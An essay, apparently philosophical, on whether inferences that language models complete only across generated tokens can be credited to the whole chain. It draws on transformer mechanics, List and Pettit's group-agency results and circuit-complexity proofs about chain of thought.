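# Inferences that language models complete only across generated tokens, and whether they show attitudes held by the whole chain

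## How a language model writes an answer, and what one forward pass is

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a neural network that writes text by predicting one small piece at a time. A model that answers two simple questions correctly may still fail a question that combines them if it has to answer immediately, but it often succeeds if it first writes out some intermediate steps. Complexity theorists have proved, under standard assumptions, that such steps are unavoidable for some problems. When a model needs these steps, its conclusion seems to come from the whole sequence rather than from any single step. Philosophers have argued that a committee can hold a judgment that is not simply the judgment of its members, and one can ask whether the same is true of a model's sequence of written steps. Any answer depends on how these models produce text, and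 in particular on what counts as one step.

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" The answer needs two facts in order: John Lennon performed the song, and his spouse was Yoko Ono. Researchers call this a two-hop question, and they call Lennon, whom the question never names, the bridge entity.

A model can answer directly or write a chain of thought first. When it answers directly, it writes "Yoko Ono" straight away, and any combining of the two facts happens inside the network, which is called latent reasoning. The model may not combine them, because the song and the widow are associated closely enough that it could go straight from one to the other. Biran and colleagues therefore discard the question for any model that completes "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono". In a chain of thought, the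 model writes intermediate tokens before the answer, as in "The performer is John Lennon, whose spouse is Yoko Ono."

Tokens are the units in which the model reads and writes, each a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. If, for simplicity, we count every word and punctuation mark here as one token, the question is ten tokens long and the written-out answer, without its full stop, is eleven. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that the network turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector. The vector starts out generic, and a stack of layers refines it according to context. The models that Biran and colleagues examined have between 32 and 80 layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention gives every position in the text a weighted mix of information from other positions. In models that write text from left to right, a position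 can receive information only from itself and earlier positions. So the vector at "Imagine" can reflect that the question is about a performer's spouse, but the vector at "Who" can't reflect anything that comes after it.

After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. One run through all the layers, ending in these probabilities, is called a forward pass. A separate piece of software then picks a token according to the probabilities, a step called sampling, adds it to the end of the text and starts the next run. Sloan (2026), in *Where is it like to be a language model?*, writes the whole procedure as a short loop in which one line calls the network and the rest, including the sampling, is ordinary programming.

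### How earlier work reaches later passes

In the written-out answer, the network has already produced nine tokens by the time it has to predict "Yoko". Some of the work behind those nine tokens is available to the new pass, and Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, set out the two routes by which it can arrive. Write $h_i^{\ell}$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, with $L$ layers in all, $p_i$ for the probabilities at the top and $x_{i+1}$ for the token that sampling picks. The routes are then

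$$\text{attention: } h_i^{\ell} \to h_j^{\ell+1} \;\; (i \le j), \qquad \text{token: } h_i^{L} \to p_i \to x_{i+1} \to h_{i+1}^{0}.$$

Attention passes information from earlier positions to later ones through cached state. For each position, each layer computes a key, which helps determine how much weight later positions give it, and a value, which is the content they receive. *Beyond Speedup* (2026) defines the key-value cache as the stored keys and values of all past tokens at every layer. With the cache in memory, the network only has to run new computations at the newest position.

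Through this route, layer 21 at a new position can use what layer 20 produced at an old one, but layer 5 cannot. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) calls cached work "depth-frozen" because only higher layers can ever use it. The top layer has no layer above it, so the cache does not hold its output. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) illustrates the consequence with a man who takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. If the network resolves "bank" to a river bank only at its sixth layer, layers one to five at every later word still work with an ambiguous "bank". The paper reproduces an exchange in which a 2025 model first advised the man on footwear for a river bank and then, when asked about cash machines, answered that he was highly likely to find one there.

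The same restriction caps the amount of step-by-step work that the cache can support. Take any path from a token in the text to the next prediction. It may stay at one position or pass through thirty, but every read through attention lands one layer higher, so after $L$ layers the path has reached the top. More text gives the network more places to work in parallel and no extra rungs to climb. Mozer and colleagues put the point in terms of a state that the network must keep updating: each new version depends on the one before, so in general it has to sit higher in the stack, until the layers run out. (Some updates collapse into a single formula that a layer can apply at once, and those escape the problem.)

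To answer the Imagine question directly, the model therefore has to complete both hops in one forward pass. If it identifies Lennon at layer 20 of 32, it has twelve layers left to find his spouse, and it can't use anything the first twenty layers could have retrieved about him.

Once sampling has picked "John" and then "Lennon", the name enters at the bottom of the stack like any other input, so all 32 layers are available for the second hop. But each token carries little information, at most $\log_2 128{,}000 \approx 17$ bits for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. The top-layer vector used to choose the token is far larger. In Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, it consists of 1,152 numbers of 16 bits each, about a thousand times the 18 bits that a token from that model's larger vocabulary can carry. Some of that capacity may hold nothing useful, but alternatives that the vector represented and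 the model did not write cannot return to the bottom layer. This hardly matters for a two-hop question, because the second hop needs only the name.

Serial depth, the number of computing steps that must happen one after another, measures the difference between the routes. Counting layers gives a first estimate. A direct answer from a 32-layer model has a depth of 32 layers at its first token. In the written-out answer, "Yoko" is the tenth token, so the longest path to it can pass through 320 layers. Wang and colleagues state the general rule that serial depth grows with the number of generated tokens times the number of layers.

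Layers are a rough unit, though, as Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. It is unclear whether a small rescaling operation should count as a layer, and one attention layer involves more consecutive steps than one simple multiplication. They instead use a measure from complexity theory. They break the network's computation into elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and define depth as the longest chain of operations in the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. They also limit the circuit's size, because otherwise an enormous lookup table could make almost anything look shallow. Summing $n$ numbers in pairs takes $\log_2 n$ rounds, so longer texts do add a little depth. For Gemma 3 1B, the bound is $4370 + 8\log_2 T$ for a text of $T$ tokens, which adds eight steps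 whenever the text doubles and reaches 4,490 at the model's maximum length. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* allows more to happen in one elementary step and arrives at 1,954 for the same model. Both figures are upper bounds, and they differ too much for the absolute number to mean much, but the comparison between one pass and many holds whichever unit is used.

Both works mainly study depth that no readable text interrupts, to find out how much a model can work out without writing it down. By that measure, a long chain of thought is no deeper than one pass, since every path from the top layer of one pass to the bottom layer of the next goes through a written token.

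All of this describes the standard transformer, which nearly every current language model uses, but some designs differ. A looped transformer repeats its layers several times before it emits a token. The Chinese model Kimi-K3 uses a variant of attention that, according to Redwood Research, raises its depth moderately. More radical proposals add a wide route from the top layer back to the bottom. Wang and colleagues feed the top-layer vector back in together with the sampled token, and *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) also lets each layer draw on the previous position's outputs at its own depth and deeper. Tirosh and colleagues tested such a route on a task that requires tracking successive reshufflings of five objects. Ordinary two-layer transformers were at chance from twelve reshufflings on, even with eight times the training, while two-layer networks with the extra route solved sequences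 of twelve perfectly. These are research models of up to about a billion parameters. The makers of the largest commercial systems mostly keep their designs private, although Redwood Research quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of its frontier models is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

### Three things called a single forward pass

Writers use "one run through all the layers" to mean at least three different things, and the differences matter a lot when we ask which pass did what.

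In its narrowest use, "forward pass" means the computation at one position, with the cache supplying everything from earlier positions. This is what the hardware does while a model is writing. In a wider use, it means a run over every position in the text so far. *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) describes both. The model reads the entire prompt "in one forward pass", which fills the cache, and then produces tokens one at a time, computing only at the new position.

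The loosest use of "a single forward pass" covers any answer given without generated intermediate tokens. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, uses the term for problems where the model had to give a number immediately, with no reasoning. Some of his prompts put filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, between the problem and the answer. This raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 on fairly easy competition mathematics from 45% to 51%. The filler is part of the prompt, so the model samples none of it, and it adds positions without adding layers. The term is therefore fair as a description of depth, at least for the first token of the answer. It can be wrong as a count of runs, because an answer may take more than one token, so "direct answering" is a safer name.

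For the Imagine example the counts come out as follows, stopping at the word "Ono".

| What counts as one pass | "Yoko Ono" at once | Written-out answer |
|---|---|---|
| Work at one position, using the cache | 11 | 20 |
| A run over the whole text so far | 2 | 11 |
| An answer without intermediate tokens | 1 | does not apply |

The machinery does not settle which of the upper two rows is right, because caching and recomputing from scratch give the same values, apart from small rounding differences. The vectors at a position depend only on the tokens up to that position, so adding a token at the end changes none of them. Without the cache, the model gives the same response more slowly. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) also notes, for a single attention unit, that recalculating the stored keys and values would give identical results.

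Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, build their account on this fact. They treat the model as one function $\mathcal{M}$ applied again and again to a growing text,

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus \mathcal{M}(S_k),$$

where $S_0$ is the user's input and $\oplus$ means adding a token at the end. Their picture is of a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds and who may add one word before each reset. Whatever the person worked out and did not write down is gone. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, stress that unwritten work survives in the cache. I take these to be compatible: once the weights and the tokens are fixed, the cache is fixed too, so it holds no further information. What it holds is labour already done.

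Still, the two descriptions divide the work differently. Just before "Yoko", the text is nineteen tokens long. Described position by position, an earlier pass ranked "John" first and a later pass finds the spouse. Described as a run over the whole text, the latest pass repeats nearly all the work that led to "John" and also finds the spouse, so both hops happen inside it. Even then, the second hop starts from the words "John Lennon", which are in the input because an earlier sampling step put them there, and not from a result passed directly from the first hop within that run. Under both descriptions, the first hop's result has to leave the network as output and return as input before the second hop can use it.

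A model may have already found Yoko Ono internally before it writes a word about Lennon, in which case a single pass has made the inference and the written steps merely accompany it. Experiments are needed to tell whether this happens. If it doesn't, there is a difficulty for Sloan's view that "the model" just is the forward pass. Sloan rejects a comparison with a swarm of bees because a single pass, unlike a single bee, is useful by itself. But a pass can be useful by itself without having done what the series did. One pass went from the song to its performer, and another, given the performer's name, went from the performer to the spouse. If each pass makes only one hop, it is unclear what, on Sloan's view, made the two-hop inference.

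## What it takes for a group to hold attitudes its members lack

When no single step in a process draws a conclusion, we could credit the conclusion to the process as a whole. Philosophers have worked out in some detail what that would take when the parts are people. They started from a problem in law that Kornhauser and Sager noticed in the 1980s: a court with several judges can reach an odd result if its verdict depends on more than one finding. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, borrow an example with three judges.

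Three judges hear a claim for breach of contract. By law, the court should find the defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. All three accept this rule, but they disagree about the facts.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

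Each judge's views are consistent, but the majority views in the bottom row are not. A court that took a majority vote on every question would hold that there was a contract, that the defendant breached it, and that the defendant is not liable. This happens because different majorities support the findings of contract and breach. Judges 1 and 3 find a contract, judges 2 and 3 find a breach, and only judge 3 finds both.

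The court could avoid the contradiction by voting only on liability, in which case the defendant wins. Or it could vote only on the two findings and apply the law to them to reach a verdict, which philosophers call a premise-based procedure. The court then finds the defendant liable, although two of the three judges disagree.

A group can even adopt a conclusion that all its members reject. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees who own their company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a safety measure, such as a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should do it if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss. Employee 1 doubts that the guard would work, employee 2 doubts that the danger is serious, and employee 3 doubts that they can bear the loss, but each accepts the other two premises. Each premise therefore passes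 by two votes to one, and under a premise-based procedure the company gives up the pay rise, although all three employees oppose doing so.

Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, calls the general problem the discursive dilemma and argues that it will arise for any group that avows purposes. It can arise even when the group votes on the questions at different meetings. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and has to decide in September whether to cut other spending. If the members divide as the judges did, a majority will oppose the cuts that the earlier votes require, and the party will have to overrule that majority or revise a position already on record.

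### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit prove that the problem extends well beyond majority voting. They treat a judgment as a yes or no, with no degrees of confidence. A group of at least two people judges a list of propositions that includes $P$, $Q$, their conjunction $P \wedge Q$ and its negation $\neg(P \wedge Q)$. A person's judgment set is the set of propositions that the person accepts. It is complete if, for each proposition on the list, it contains either the proposition or its negation. It is consistent if it never contains both, and deductively closed if it contains everything on the list that follows logically from its contents.

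An aggregation function takes in everyone's judgment sets and returns one set for the group. List and Pettit put three conditions on it:

- **Universal domain.** The function works for every possible combination of individual sets, provided that each set is complete, consistent and deductively closed.
- **Anonymity.** The result stays the same if members swap judgment sets with one another.
- **Systematicity.** The group's judgment on each proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

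The theorem is that no function satisfying all three conditions always gives the group a complete, consistent and deductively closed set.

The judges' table provides most of the proof for a group of three. Let $P$ be "there was a valid contract" and $Q$ be "there was a breach". Two judges accept $P$, two accept $Q$, and two accept $\neg(P \wedge Q)$. Under anonymity, only the number of supporters can matter, and under systematicity, the court must treat propositions with equal support the same way. So the court accepts all three or none. If it accepts all three, closure adds $P \wedge Q$, and the court contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept $P \wedge Q$, which entails $P$, but the court has not accepted $P$. For larger odd groups, List and Pettit add pairs of members who cancel each other out. For even groups, they split the members equally between $P \wedge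 Q$ and its negation, so the group has to accept both or neither.

Nothing in this argument mentions majorities. It applies equally to two-thirds rules, to unanimity and even to a rule that sides with the minority.

A group that has to reach conclusions must therefore relax a condition, and most ways of doing so keep its judgments close to its members' judgments. If an odd number of members can be lined up from left to right so that, on every question, those who say yes all stand to one side of those who say no, majority voting works and gives the group the judgments of the person in the middle. A group that drops anonymity can adopt one person's judgments. A group that drops completeness can require a very large majority and have no view when it doesn't get one. For $k$ questions the majority must exceed $(k-1)/k$, which for the court's three questions means all three judges. List and Pettit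 warn that such a group would often be unable to get anything done.

The premise-based procedure drops systematicity, since the court's view on liability no longer comes from the votes on liability. The court's view can therefore differ from its members' views. According to Moen's *Eliminating Group Agency* (2021), List and Pettit consider dropping systematicity the most attractive solution.

### From proposition-wise to set-wise dependence

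List and Pettit (2006), in *Group agency and supervenience*, ask what connection remains between a group's judgments and those of its members. They think there must be one, because a group acts only through its members. In philosophers' terms, the group's judgments supervene on the members' contributions, which means they cannot differ unless the contributions differ too. This dependence could be proposition-wise, where the members' views on a proposition fix the group's view on that same proposition, or set-wise, where only their views across many propositions fix it. List and Pettit argue that for a rational group it cannot generally be proposition-wise.

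Suppose that judge 1 in the court case now finds no valid contract either. Judge 1 still thinks that the defendant is not liable, so all three opinions on liability stay the same. But only judge 3 now finds a contract, so the premise-based court reverses its verdict and clears the defendant. Someone could therefore work out the verdict from all the judges' views and the procedure, but not from their opinions on liability alone.

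The 2002 theorem does not quite establish this conclusion. Systematicity requires both that each judgment depend only on the votes on that proposition and that every proposition follow the same pattern, and a group can drop the second requirement while keeping the first. Suppose the court makes a positive finding on contract, breach or liability only if all three judges agree, and otherwise makes the negative finding. Its views on those three questions will always be complete and consistent, and each will depend only on the votes on that question. But a single judge can block any positive finding, and adding one more question can make the court inconsistent. If the court in the original table is also asked whether there was a contract or a breach or both, all three judges answer yes, so the court holds that at least one was present after holding that neither was. The 2006 claim therefore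 needs the word "generally", because some groups can form complete and consistent views with proposition-wise dependence, depending on how their questions are logically related.

### The autonomy thesis

In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, List and Pettit build on these results to argue for the autonomy thesis, the broader claim that a group agent's attitudes can differ from those of its members and are "not readily reducible to the attitudes of individuals" (quoted in Flanagan 2017, *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*). They also firmly deny that groups contain anything beyond people and the way they organise themselves.

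The thesis applies only to groups that qualify as agents. Moen lists three kinds of standard in the book: a group's attitudes must be consistent with one another, they must generally be true given the available evidence, and someone must be able to act on them for the group. List and Pettit rely on Daniel Dennett's idea that a system, whatever it is made of, is an agent if the best way to interpret its behaviour is to attribute beliefs and desires to it and expect it to act on them rationally.

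Moen also reports List and Pettit's point that two groups whose members have identical attitudes may form different attitudes. In the court example, the judges' attitudes settle the verdict only once we know which of the two procedures the court uses, so the group's attitudes must depend partly on its organisation. In *Group doxastic rationality need not supervene on individual rationality*, a reply to the 2006 paper, Ross accepts that List and Pettit can derive no impossibility theorem against set-wise dependence, but sees empirical reasons to doubt that the rationality of groups depends on that of individuals even in this looser way. If Ross is right, groups are more independent of their members than List and Pettit want them to be.

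Roth (2014), in *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own*, points out that the dilemma cannot establish all of this without a further argument that we cannot do without treating certain groups as rational. One such argument is that the best theory of social life attributes attitudes to groups. Roth finds this weak, because social science has rival theories that mention only individuals. Another argument starts from the members' own position. People who run a political party together have to decide what the party stands for, and they can't pursue its aims if it keeps contradicting itself.

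Even then, a sceptic could say that "the party believes that taxes are too high" just summarises what its members believe, so counting the party as a further believer would count the same beliefs twice. In the dilemma, however, "the court holds the defendant liable" can't be a summary of what the judges think about liability, because most of them think the defendant is not liable.

### Weaker attitudes, strategic votes and unreflective rules

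Sylvan, in *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012), accepts that groups can be agents but denies that List and Pettit have shown groups' attitudes to be irreducible to their members' attitudes. On Sylvan's reading, they infer irreducibility from two facts, that group agents must often believe what few of their members believe, and that a group's belief in one proposition must often "depend on" its members' attitudes to other propositions. Sylvan objects that "depend on" is ambiguous and that on its only true reading the second fact has no bearing on reducibility. One way to see the worry is to separate what brings a belief about from what it consists in. The judges' findings on contract and breach bring about the court's verdict, but it doesn't follow that the court's belief in liability consists in those findings.

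Sylvan's alternative is that a group's belief in $P$ may consist in members' attitudes to $P$ that are weaker than belief. A judge who privately thinks that the defendant is not liable may still be willing to let "liable" stand as the court's view. If every judge is willing to do this, each of the court's beliefs matches an attitude that every judge has to the same proposition. Sylvan notes that theories of this kind are popular in work on joint belief and that List and Pettit never discuss them.

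The proposal fits many committees, whose members go along with results they voted against. But this willingness seems to come too late to explain the verdict. When judge 1 had second thoughts about the contract, the court's verdict flipped, and what the judges were willing to accept presumably flipped with it. Their willingness followed the verdict, which followed from their views on other questions. A willingness from the start to accept whatever the procedure produced would be an attitude to the procedure, with little to do with liability in particular. So Sylvan may be right about what a group's belief consists in, while List and Pettit remain right about what it takes to predict it. How much autonomy the group's attitudes retain then depends on whether calling them "reducible" is a claim about what they consist in or about how they can be predicted. Sylvan argues separately that the claim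 about prediction is either false or uncontroversial, and it does look uncontroversial for a court with a published procedure.

Moen objects that we explain groups better if we stop treating them as agents. The court's verdict departs from its judges' opinions only if they vote sincerely, and people who care about a result often have reason not to. Moen describes a committee that should give a junior academic tenure if and only if the candidate is both a good researcher and a good teacher. Member A thinks the candidate is both, B thinks the candidate is only a good researcher, and C thinks the candidate is only a good teacher. If they vote honestly under a premise-based procedure, the candidate gets tenure, even though B and C both oppose it. If B and C care most about the outcome, B will deny that the candidate is a good researcher, C will deny that the candidate is a good teacher, and the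 committee will turn the candidate down.

If B and C care most about the reasons, a premise-based procedure gives them no incentive to lie. Voting on the conclusion does give them one, because by falsely supporting tenure they can make the committee adopt their views on research and teaching. Moen finds the same pattern with a third procedure, which picks the consistent set of judgments closest to the members' votes. What the members care about determines the committee's judgments, whichever procedure it uses. If so, the supposed group-level mechanism isn't needed to explain those judgments.

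This is a serious problem for using a group's own reasoning to explain how real committees behave, and Moen doubts that List and Pettit's suggestions for encouraging sincere votes would work. But the problem doesn't remove the gap between a group's attitudes and its members'. When B and C care about the reasons, the committee still grants tenure, though both of them think the candidate doesn't deserve it. When they vote strategically against tenure, the committee officially judges that the candidate is neither a good researcher nor a good teacher, which no member believes. So a group can hold a view that no member shares, even if what the members wanted may completely explain why it does. Moen's argument also assumes that the members know how the others vote and care enough to misreport their own views, so it doesn't apply to groups whose members lack that knowledge or motive.

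Flanagan accepts the mathematics but draws almost the opposite conclusion. On Flanagan's reconstruction, the results imply that the intentions we attribute to groups cannot all be both rational and fixed by a rule that takes members' attitudes as input. List and Pettit keep rationality and give up the rule. Flanagan argues that this requires an unstated premise, that we can identify a group's intention without knowing a rule that fixes it. We can identify a person's intention without knowing anything about her neurons, because she can tell us what she intends. A group can't speak for itself, and its spokesperson can learn its intention only from the members' attitudes together with a rule for combining them. Flanagan therefore keeps the rule and rejects the assumption that group intentions are always rational.

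Legal practice gives Flanagan some support. Lawyers attribute decisions to a court based on the judges' votes on the outcome, even when the published opinions reveal majority beliefs that contradict it. In Flanagan's example, the 1949 US Supreme Court case *National Mutual Insurance Co. v. Tidewater Transfer Co.*, nobody concludes that the court made no decision. Flanagan suggests that groups meet only a thinner standard of rationality, which rules out, for example, preferring $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$.

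The claim about testimony seems too strong. Reporters often work out what a company intends from what it builds and whom it hires, without knowing how its board votes. Much also depends on what counts as a rule and as rational. The premise-based procedure is a rule by Flanagan's own account, and it gives the court consistent verdicts. Flanagan classes these verdicts as consistent but not rational, because the rule resolves every conflict in advance and the group never reflects on the one in front of it. Flanagan would probably count a verdict as rational if the members noticed the inconsistency and voted on which judgment to revise. Moen takes nearly the opposite view, that the result of such deliberation reflects bargaining between individuals, and that a fixed mechanism is a more plausible candidate for a group's own reasoning. Neither settles whether applying a rule mechanically can amount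 to reasoning.

Flanagan's argument does not refute set-wise dependence, because a function from members' whole judgment sets to the group's judgment is itself a rule. Flanagan quotes a sentence from the 2011 book saying that some group attitudes are "not a systematic function of the attitudes of members", and reads it as denying that any rule determines them. If "systematic" means the same there as in the theorem, the claim is weaker than Flanagan takes it to be and fits the 2006 paper better.

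### Three conditions to keep apart

The court case makes it easy to confuse three ways a group can go beyond its members. The division below comes from neither List and Pettit nor their critics.

- **Acceptance condition.** The group accepts something that most or all of its members do not accept.
- **Dependence condition.** The group's view on a proposition is not a function of its members' views on that proposition.
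- **Inference condition.** The group completes an inference that no member makes.

Suppose a letting agency is asked who employs the tenant of a certain flat. One clerk looks up the tenant and passes on only the name. A second clerk, who doesn't know which flat the question is about, looks up that person's employer. The agency can now answer the question, though neither clerk has put the two facts together.

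| Case | Acceptance | Dependence | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three judges, premise-based procedure | met | met | not met |
| Three employees, premise-based procedure | met | met | met, if applying the procedure counts as inferring |
| Two judges for liability and one against, where liability needs unanimity and the default is "not liable" | met | not met | not met |
| Two clerks | met, but neither has a view | met, but neither has a view | met, if passing on the name counts as inferring |

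The two premise-based cases differ in whether any member can make the group's inference. Judge 3 accepts both findings and infers liability from them, as the court does, but no employee accepts all three premises, so none can infer the sacrifice from them. Under the unanimity rule, the court holds that the defendant is not liable, which only one judge believes, but its view still depends only on the votes on liability.

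The autonomy thesis requires the dependence condition. List and Pettit argue for this condition in their 2006 paper, and the book similarly claims, in words Flanagan also quotes, that a rational group's attitudes cannot be a "majoritarian or other equally simple function" of its members' attitudes. The acceptance condition describes a possible result of dependence. List and Pettit write in 2006 that a group "may" hold judgments that are not continuous with its members' own, and a premise-based court still satisfies the dependence condition when its judges happen to agree on everything. The acceptance condition is not sufficient either, as the unanimity rule shows.

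The thesis doesn't require the inference condition, since List and Pettit introduce the problem with a case in which one judge makes the court's inference. They do value having the group derive its own conclusions. Moen quotes the book's remark that premise-based procedures lead a group to act "in the manner of a reason-driven agent", because the group derives its conclusions from its own premises. But a group can do that whether or not a member has made the same derivation.

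The clerks satisfy all three conditions, at least on a generous view of inference, but they differ greatly from List and Pettit's cases. In the theorem, every member's judgment set is complete, so a member who does not accept a proposition accepts its negation. The clerks, however, have no opinion about who employs the tenant. Anyone who combined their two beliefs would have the agency's answer, so the agency's belief is arguably quite easy to reduce to theirs. Nobody can combine the judges' views this way because they are jointly inconsistent, and a court that reaches a verdict has to overrule somebody. The autonomy thesis gets much of its force from that conflict. To apply the same argument to a sequence of tokens, one would have to show that single forward passes have views of their own that the sequence could overrule.

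## Proofs about what a transformer can compute with and without intermediate tokens

To attribute an inference to a chain of tokens rather than to any single pass, we need some reason to think that a single pass could not have made it. Complexity theory gives such a reason for certain problems. The proofs model a transformer that answers directly as a circuit of limited depth, then show what more it can compute when it generates intermediate tokens.

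### Circuits of fixed depth

A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of logic gates. Each gate computes a simple function of the input bits or earlier gates' outputs that it takes in, and the last gate gives the answer. The circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit handles inputs of only one length, so theorists study families with one circuit for each input length $n$ and ask how size and depth grow with $n$.

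The class $\mathsf{TC}^0$ contains the yes-or-no problems that such a family can solve when its depth is the same for all input lengths and its size grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. The gates are NOT, which takes one input, and AND, OR and MAJORITY, which can take any number. MAJORITY outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. A longer input gets more gates in parallel but no more consecutive steps. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) note in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* that this is enough to sort and to multiply or divide whole numbers. Without MAJORITY gates the class shrinks to $\mathsf{AC}^0$, whose circuits provably cannot tell whether a long string contains an odd or an even number of 1s.

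A transformer that answers directly falls inside $\mathsf{TC}^0$ because its number of layers is fixed. In each layer, every position scores the positions it can see, turns the scores into weights and adds up the weighted vectors. A $\mathsf{TC}^0$ circuit can multiply two numbers, divide them, or add up $n$ of them at once, all in constant depth, and it can do this for every position simultaneously. So if one layer costs depth $c$, then $L$ layers cost $cL$, and a longer text makes the circuit wider without making it deeper. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey from August 2026, describe the proofs in this way, as small circuits for the parts of a layer that one then stitches together. (The earlier figures for serial depth crept up with text length only because that measure adds numbers two at a time.)

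The argument depends on limited precision. Each number is usually stored in about $\log_2 n$ bits for a text of $n$ tokens, which is about enough to represent a position in the text. For a million tokens, that is about twenty bits. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, transformers with this precision and enough width can solve essentially exactly the problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that if the number of bits stays constant as the text grows, transformers that answer directly can solve only problems in $\mathsf{AC}^0$. They also noticed that earlier proofs rounded a long sum once, at the end, whereas real hardware rounds after every addition. They proved the $\mathsf{TC}^0$ result again with this rounding for numbers without exponents, but left it open for the floating-point numbers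 that computers normally use.

Most of what follows depends on the class $\mathsf{NC}^1$, in which gates take at most two inputs but depth may grow in proportion to $\log n$. $\mathsf{NC}^1$ contains everything in $\mathsf{TC}^0$, and nearly all complexity theorists believe that it also contains problems outside $\mathsf{TC}^0$.

### Composing permutations of five objects

Take five letters in a row, A B C D E, and a list of instructions for rearranging them.

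| Instruction | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| Swap the first two | B A C D E |
| Move the first to the end | A C D E B |
| Swap the first two | C A D E B |
| Move the last to the front | B C A D E |

There are 120 possible rows and 120 possible instructions. A model that writes down the row after each instruction needs only the previous row and the current instruction to find the next row. A fixed table of 14,400 entries covers every case, so later steps are no harder than earlier ones. If a row counts as one token, a list of a thousand instructions takes a thousand tokens.

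A model that has to give the final row at once can still save time, because two consecutive instructions can be combined into a single rearrangement. A network could merge the first instruction with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, all in parallel, then keep merging the results until one rearrangement is left. A thousand instructions take ten rounds. The number of rounds for $n$ instructions grows like $\log_2 n$, which puts the problem in $\mathsf{NC}^1$, but a network that merges this way runs out of layers once the list is long enough.

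There might be a shortcut, as there is for some problems that look similar. To add a long list of numbers modulo 7, you can ignore the order, count how often each number occurs and finish with a small calculation, all within $\mathsf{TC}^0$. Rearrangements of four or fewer objects also reduce to this kind of counting. Rearrangements of five objects don't, and David Barrington proved in 1986 that they are as hard as any problem in $\mathsf{NC}^1$. A constant-depth circuit can translate any $\mathsf{NC}^1$ problem into a list of rearrangements that leaves all five objects in place exactly when the answer is yes, so a $\mathsf{TC}^0$ circuit for the rearrangement problem would yield one for every problem in $\mathsf{NC}^1$.

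Li and colleagues conclude that if $\mathsf{TC}^0 \neq \mathsf{NC}^1$, no fixed-depth transformer can solve the problem at all lengths without intermediate tokens, even with logarithmic precision and a width that grows as a power of $n$. A much narrower transformer with constant precision can solve it by generating a chain of tokens about as long as the list.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on the task, asking where one of the five objects ended up. Without a chain, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the same as guessing. To test whether a chain helps only by supplying more correct labels to learn from, they trained other networks to predict the same partial results at earlier positions, but never fed those results back in as input. Those networks did not solve the task well either. With a chain, the networks succeeded, even on a strict measure that required every token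 of the chain to be right, given the correct tokens before it.

On addition modulo 7, shallow networks with the extra labels did well without a chain at moderate lengths, but a chain still helped a good deal on long lists. A chain can thus help even when the problem is in $\mathsf{TC}^0$, so its benefit doesn't prove that a single pass could not have solved the problem.

### How much a chain adds, by length

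Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, relate the number of tokens $t(n)$ to the time and memory of a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Write $\mathsf{CoT}(t)$ for the problems that some transformer can solve with $t$ intermediate tokens. Then

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t), \qquad \mathsf{CoT}(t) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t + \log n), \qquad \mathsf{CoT}(t) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t^2 + n^2),$$

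where the tilde means that logarithmic factors don't count. So $t$ tokens are enough for $t$ steps of ordinary computing, and they can't replace much more than $t^2 + n^2$ steps. Together with the tighter result of Li and colleagues for very short chains, and with results that Kolaitis and Sengupta collect, this gives the following picture at logarithmic precision.

| Tokens before the answer | What transformers can solve |
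|---|---|
| None | Only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ |
| About $\log n$ | Still only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ |
| About $n$ | Everything a finite-state machine can solve, including the permutation problem, but nothing that needs much more than $n^2$ time |
| A fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| No limit | Everything a Turing machine can compute |

Very short chains add so little because a wide circuit can check every possible chain. Suppose the prompt has 1,000 tokens and the chain has ten tokens, each 0 or 1, so only 1,024 chains are possible. A circuit can hold a copy of the network for each chain, and each copy can check, token by token, whether the network would have written that chain. Exactly one chain passes, and the circuit outputs its answer. The copies run in parallel, so the depth stays constant, and with $\log n$ tokens from any fixed vocabulary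 the number of copies stays below some power of $n$. Merrill and Sabharwal had shown only that such chains stay within the problems solvable with logarithmic memory, a class that may be larger than $\mathsf{TC}^0$.

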